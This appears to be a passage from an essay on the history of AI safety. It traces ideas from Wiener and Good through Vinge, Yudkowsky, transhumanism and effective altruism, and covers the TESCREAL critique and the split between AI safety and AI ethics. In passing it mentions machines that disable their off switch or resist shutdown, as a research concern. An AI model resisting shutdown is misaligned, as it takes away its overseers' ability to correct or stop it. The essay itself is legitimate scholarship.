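The early warnings may have influenced later writers who did not cite them. Vinge credited Good with a "Meta-Golden Rule", which he paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He clearly remembered hearing it in the 1960s, but he could not find where Good had published it, even with help from people online. If Vinge had left the rule out for lack of a source, readers of his paper could not have known that he had heard it.

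Conversations usually leave no record. Wiener wrote in *Cybernetics* that he discussed the ideas of cybernetics with Turing on a visit to England in 1947. He did not say whether they talked about machines taking control, but Turing was predicting it in public four years later. Turing had worked with Good during the war. Horvitz, who knew Good personally, went on to lead the AAAI panel, another link that no list of references would reveal. According to Muehlhauser, the Extropians had agreed to keep their early email discussions private.

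Minsky used two of Wiener's cautionary tales in his afterword to Vinge's *True Names*, so readers could have absorbed Wiener's point without hearing of Wiener. They could also have got it from the stories themselves, as Wiener did. The rediscoveries are less independent than they look, because nearly everyone involved had grown up with the same tales of robots and badly worded wishes.

A citation can also exaggerate influence, since an author may add it after working out the argument. People who trace the field's history usually have a view of the field, and critics of AI safety choose ancestors too. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* uses Wiener's 1960 article to explain why people think of AI as an existential risk, and quotes his prediction that the dominance of machines was coming "nearer and nearer". That sentence comes from his comparison of machines with slaves. The Berkeley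 group instead quoted his sentence about purpose, which led more naturally to a technical problem. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, draws a continuous line from von Neumann and Good through Vinge to recent research on existential risk, and regards much of it as unfounded speculation.

Historians of AI have met the same difficulty. *An introduction to the history of AI* rejects the "origin myths" that Turing invented AI in 1950 or that it began at Dartmouth in 1956, and looks for several overlapping histories instead. For AI safety, the evidence suggests that Good influenced the later field directly, mostly through Vinge, and that Wiener had little direct influence until researchers looked for predecessors.

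### The community that spread the ideas

Most people who work on AI safety today did not come to it through either man. Transformer, a publication about AI, traces modern alignment work to Yudkowsky. Many prominent researchers say that his writings, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, helped them decide to join the field.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how this recruitment works. Ahmed had described the research as work in progress in a talk at Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy. They argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", which shares both values and ways of producing knowledge. One of these groups is effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Ahmed and colleagues looked at four of the community's activities:

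- **Forums and career advice:** people meet the arguments online, and advisers encourage them to take jobs where they can reduce the risk.
- **Forecasting:** members estimate when powerful AI will arrive, which affects how urgent the work seems.
- **Research:** members write papers on making AI safe and often discuss them on the same forums.
- **Prizes:** funders offer money for answers to questions they consider important.

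One account describes a hypothetical computer science student who joins a discussion group, reads *Superintelligence*, and decides on a career in reducing risks from AI. The student goes to work for an AI company, reads forum posts about safety in the evenings, and eventually realises that the community they joined now influences companies, journalists and governments. Its influence grew faster in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX funded many of its projects through the Future Fund. FTX went bankrupt within a year, but the community survived.

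This explains how a fairly small set of ideas could reach so many people so quickly, but it doesn't settle whether the ideas are true. Physics students also learn from a few standard books, take advice from their teachers and compete for prizes. It matters more whether outsiders can check the community's work and whether its members listen to them.

Transformer is critical on that point. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places. They answered that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or were too busy. A few donors also pay for much of the work. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for powerful AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, which Transformer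 disclosed in the article.

The isolation has practical advantages. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and a researcher who expects powerful AI within a few years may not want to wait. But people who already agree on the main points are less likely to notice what they have all overlooked, and Friendly AI had the same weakness in the 2000s.

### Transhumanism and extinction

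In *Cosmos-Politanism*, Bell and Taillandier trace the community's origins further back, beginning with biology. In 1924 Haldane, later Wiener's host, argued that people should take control of evolution, and predicted that embryos would one day grow outside the womb. Five years later J. D. Bernal, who studied crystals, imagined people gradually replacing their bodies with machinery. Both were socialists who wanted to abolish capitalism and favoured some eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s.

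Bell and Taillandier describe how the transhumanist movement's centre then shifted from Britain to the United States and from socialism to liberalism, while computing and AI joined biology among its main interests. By the 1990s its members disagreed sharply about politics. Max More, who co-founded the Extropians, wanted to do without almost every institution except the market. Bostrom thought that states should cooperate to prevent existential risks and that preventing human extinction could justify violating a country's sovereignty. In *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, Taillandier examines how transhumanists' visions of the future came to range from utopias to warnings of catastrophe.

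This history helps explain why some of the people most afraid of superintelligence also hoped for it, as Yudkowsky did at first. It explains less about Leveson's work on accidents or Weld and Etzioni's work on a file-deleting agent, because these researchers didn't need a theory of humanity's future to see that something could go wrong.

In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, looks further back and distinguishes human extinction from the apocalypse of religious tradition. An apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, as when God judges the living and the dead, while extinction ends that order, because the universe carries on with nobody left to care about right and wrong. He considers extinction a distinctly modern idea, so he rejects the view that fear of it is only an old religious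 fear in scientific language.

Moynihan still finds religious echoes in arguments about AI. Late medieval theologians worried about an all-powerful God whom no human idea of goodness could bind. They distinguished what God could do from what God had chosen to do, and Moynihan compares this with the distinction between unaligned and aligned superintelligence. He thinks such echoes should make people careful about how they frame the problem. For example, someone used to the idea of a final judgement may too readily expect AI to bring either paradise or doom. He admits that his own earlier book may have stretched the idea of extinction to meet a religious need. But he does not think the resemblance shows that the danger is imaginary.

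### Gebru and Torres's criticism

Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to support longtermism, take a darker view of what the field inherited. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect people to create superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Cosmism closely resembles Extropianism, and the rationalists are the community that formed around Yudkowsky. Longtermists hold that the effects of our actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

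Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their 2024 paper of the same name. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and the other six movements are closely connected to it through their history, members and donors.
2. Discriminatory attitudes survive in these movements, for instance in their preoccupation with IQ.
3. The movements promise paradise if AI goes well and extinction if it goes badly, and both beliefs encourage people to pour resources into AGI.
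4. The attempt to build AGI harms people now, especially marginalised groups, through exploited labour, environmental damage and unsafe products.
5. Companies describe this work as "AI safety" and so avoid responsibility for the harm.

On a page about the paper, DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru's research institute describes the effect as a centralisation of power.

One reply is that this judges ideas by their ancestry, a mistake philosophers call the genetic fallacy. *Against TESCREALISM* points out that by the same reasoning a person whose great-great-grandfather was a eugenicist would be a eugenicist too. It also argues that shared members are a poor reason to criticise several movements as one. The objection about ancestry is right for the technical arguments, since Haldane's views on breeding have no bearing on whether a machine with a fixed goal would disable its off switch.

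But Gebru and Torres also make claims about the present, and accusing them of the genetic fallacy does not answer those. If the people who decide which risks receive money share a prejudice, its history may help explain their choices. To show this, critics need evidence of how those people act now. A few offensive quotations or an interest in IQ is not enough to establish that seven movements are prejudiced.

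In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan finds some use in the label “TESCREAL” and compares it to explaining American politics to a medieval peasant, who would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections and free speech. Similarly, Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen both expect AI to transform the future and intelligence to spread to the stars. But Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he thinks it will kill everyone, while Andreessen thinks delay will cost lives that AI could have saved. Treating them as followers of one ideology hides the disagreement that matters most for policy. In addition, many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

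Bell and Taillandier's history partly supports both sides. The link with eugenics is real and continued after Haldane. Bostrom has defended people's freedom to choose some of their children's genes, subject to regulation. But the movement contained Marxists, liberals and opponents of all government, so its history does not show a single doctrine passing from one generation to the next.

Gebru and Torres's strongest argument, which does not depend on this history, is that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because its makers have not said what it is for. Engineers can test an X-ray-reading program against a list of requirements, but no such list exists for AGI. Bostrom and Yudkowsky described almost the same difficulty in 2011, when they compared a general machine with a toaster. They concluded that researchers needed new ways to make general systems safe, while Gebru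 and Torres concluded that people should instead build systems with clear, limited purposes.

### Why AI safety and AI ethics separated

Researchers in AI ethics, in the narrow sense often contrasted with AI safety, study harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Many of these problems would have been familiar to Wiener. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted costs competently, but its makers had chosen the wrong goal when they used each patient's cost as a stand-in for how ill they were. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

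AI safety and AI ethics had some problems in common, but they separated because they grew up in different communities. Friendly AI began among people who were thinking about the distant future, and developed on their forums with their donors' money. Much of AI ethics developed from studies of systems already in use, and it had its own conferences on fairness and accountability. *Concrete Problems* brought safety into mainstream machine learning in 2016 but set aside fairness and privacy. Students entering the two fields therefore met different colleagues and examples. They also learned to look for different evidence, because ethics researchers could measure a program's errors, while people worried about superintelligence had to reason about a machine that nobody had built.

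Each side also came to see the other as a distraction. Many ethics researchers think talk of extinction lets companies advertise the power of their products while ignoring the people those products already hurt. According to TIME, Gebru's institute studies both the AI industry's badly paid workers and the ideologies of people trying to build AGI. People who expect an existential catastrophe may regard a biased program as a serious but much smaller problem.

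By 2023, a citation could be enough to place someone on one side. People of Color in Tech's *Tech Elite's AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (2023) reported that when Yoshua Bengio began to write about "rogue AI" and cited Bostrom, Gebru tweeted that he had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the TESCREAL bundle. Someone can accept one of Bostrom's arguments without accepting transhumanism, but Gebru was right that a writer's citations show something about whom they trust.

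In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the separation rests partly on confusion about the field's name. Many safety researchers would define AI safety as preventing harm from AI. By that definition, a study of biased hiring software belongs to the field as much as a study of machines that resist shutdown. In practice, researchers and institutions often treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal and use "AI safety" mainly for catastrophes that future systems might cause.

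The two philosophers want the field to follow the broad definition. They think the boundary matters because it affects what researchers read, whom they work with, and which experts governments consult. They would judge each project by how much harm it could prevent, and they want people who study social harms included in political discussions of AI safety.

This would help where the problems overlap, as they do in the hospitals Obermeyer studied, but it would not settle how to divide the money. As Brennan points out, people who think AI could cause human extinction within 30 years will set different priorities from people who don't, whatever they call the field.
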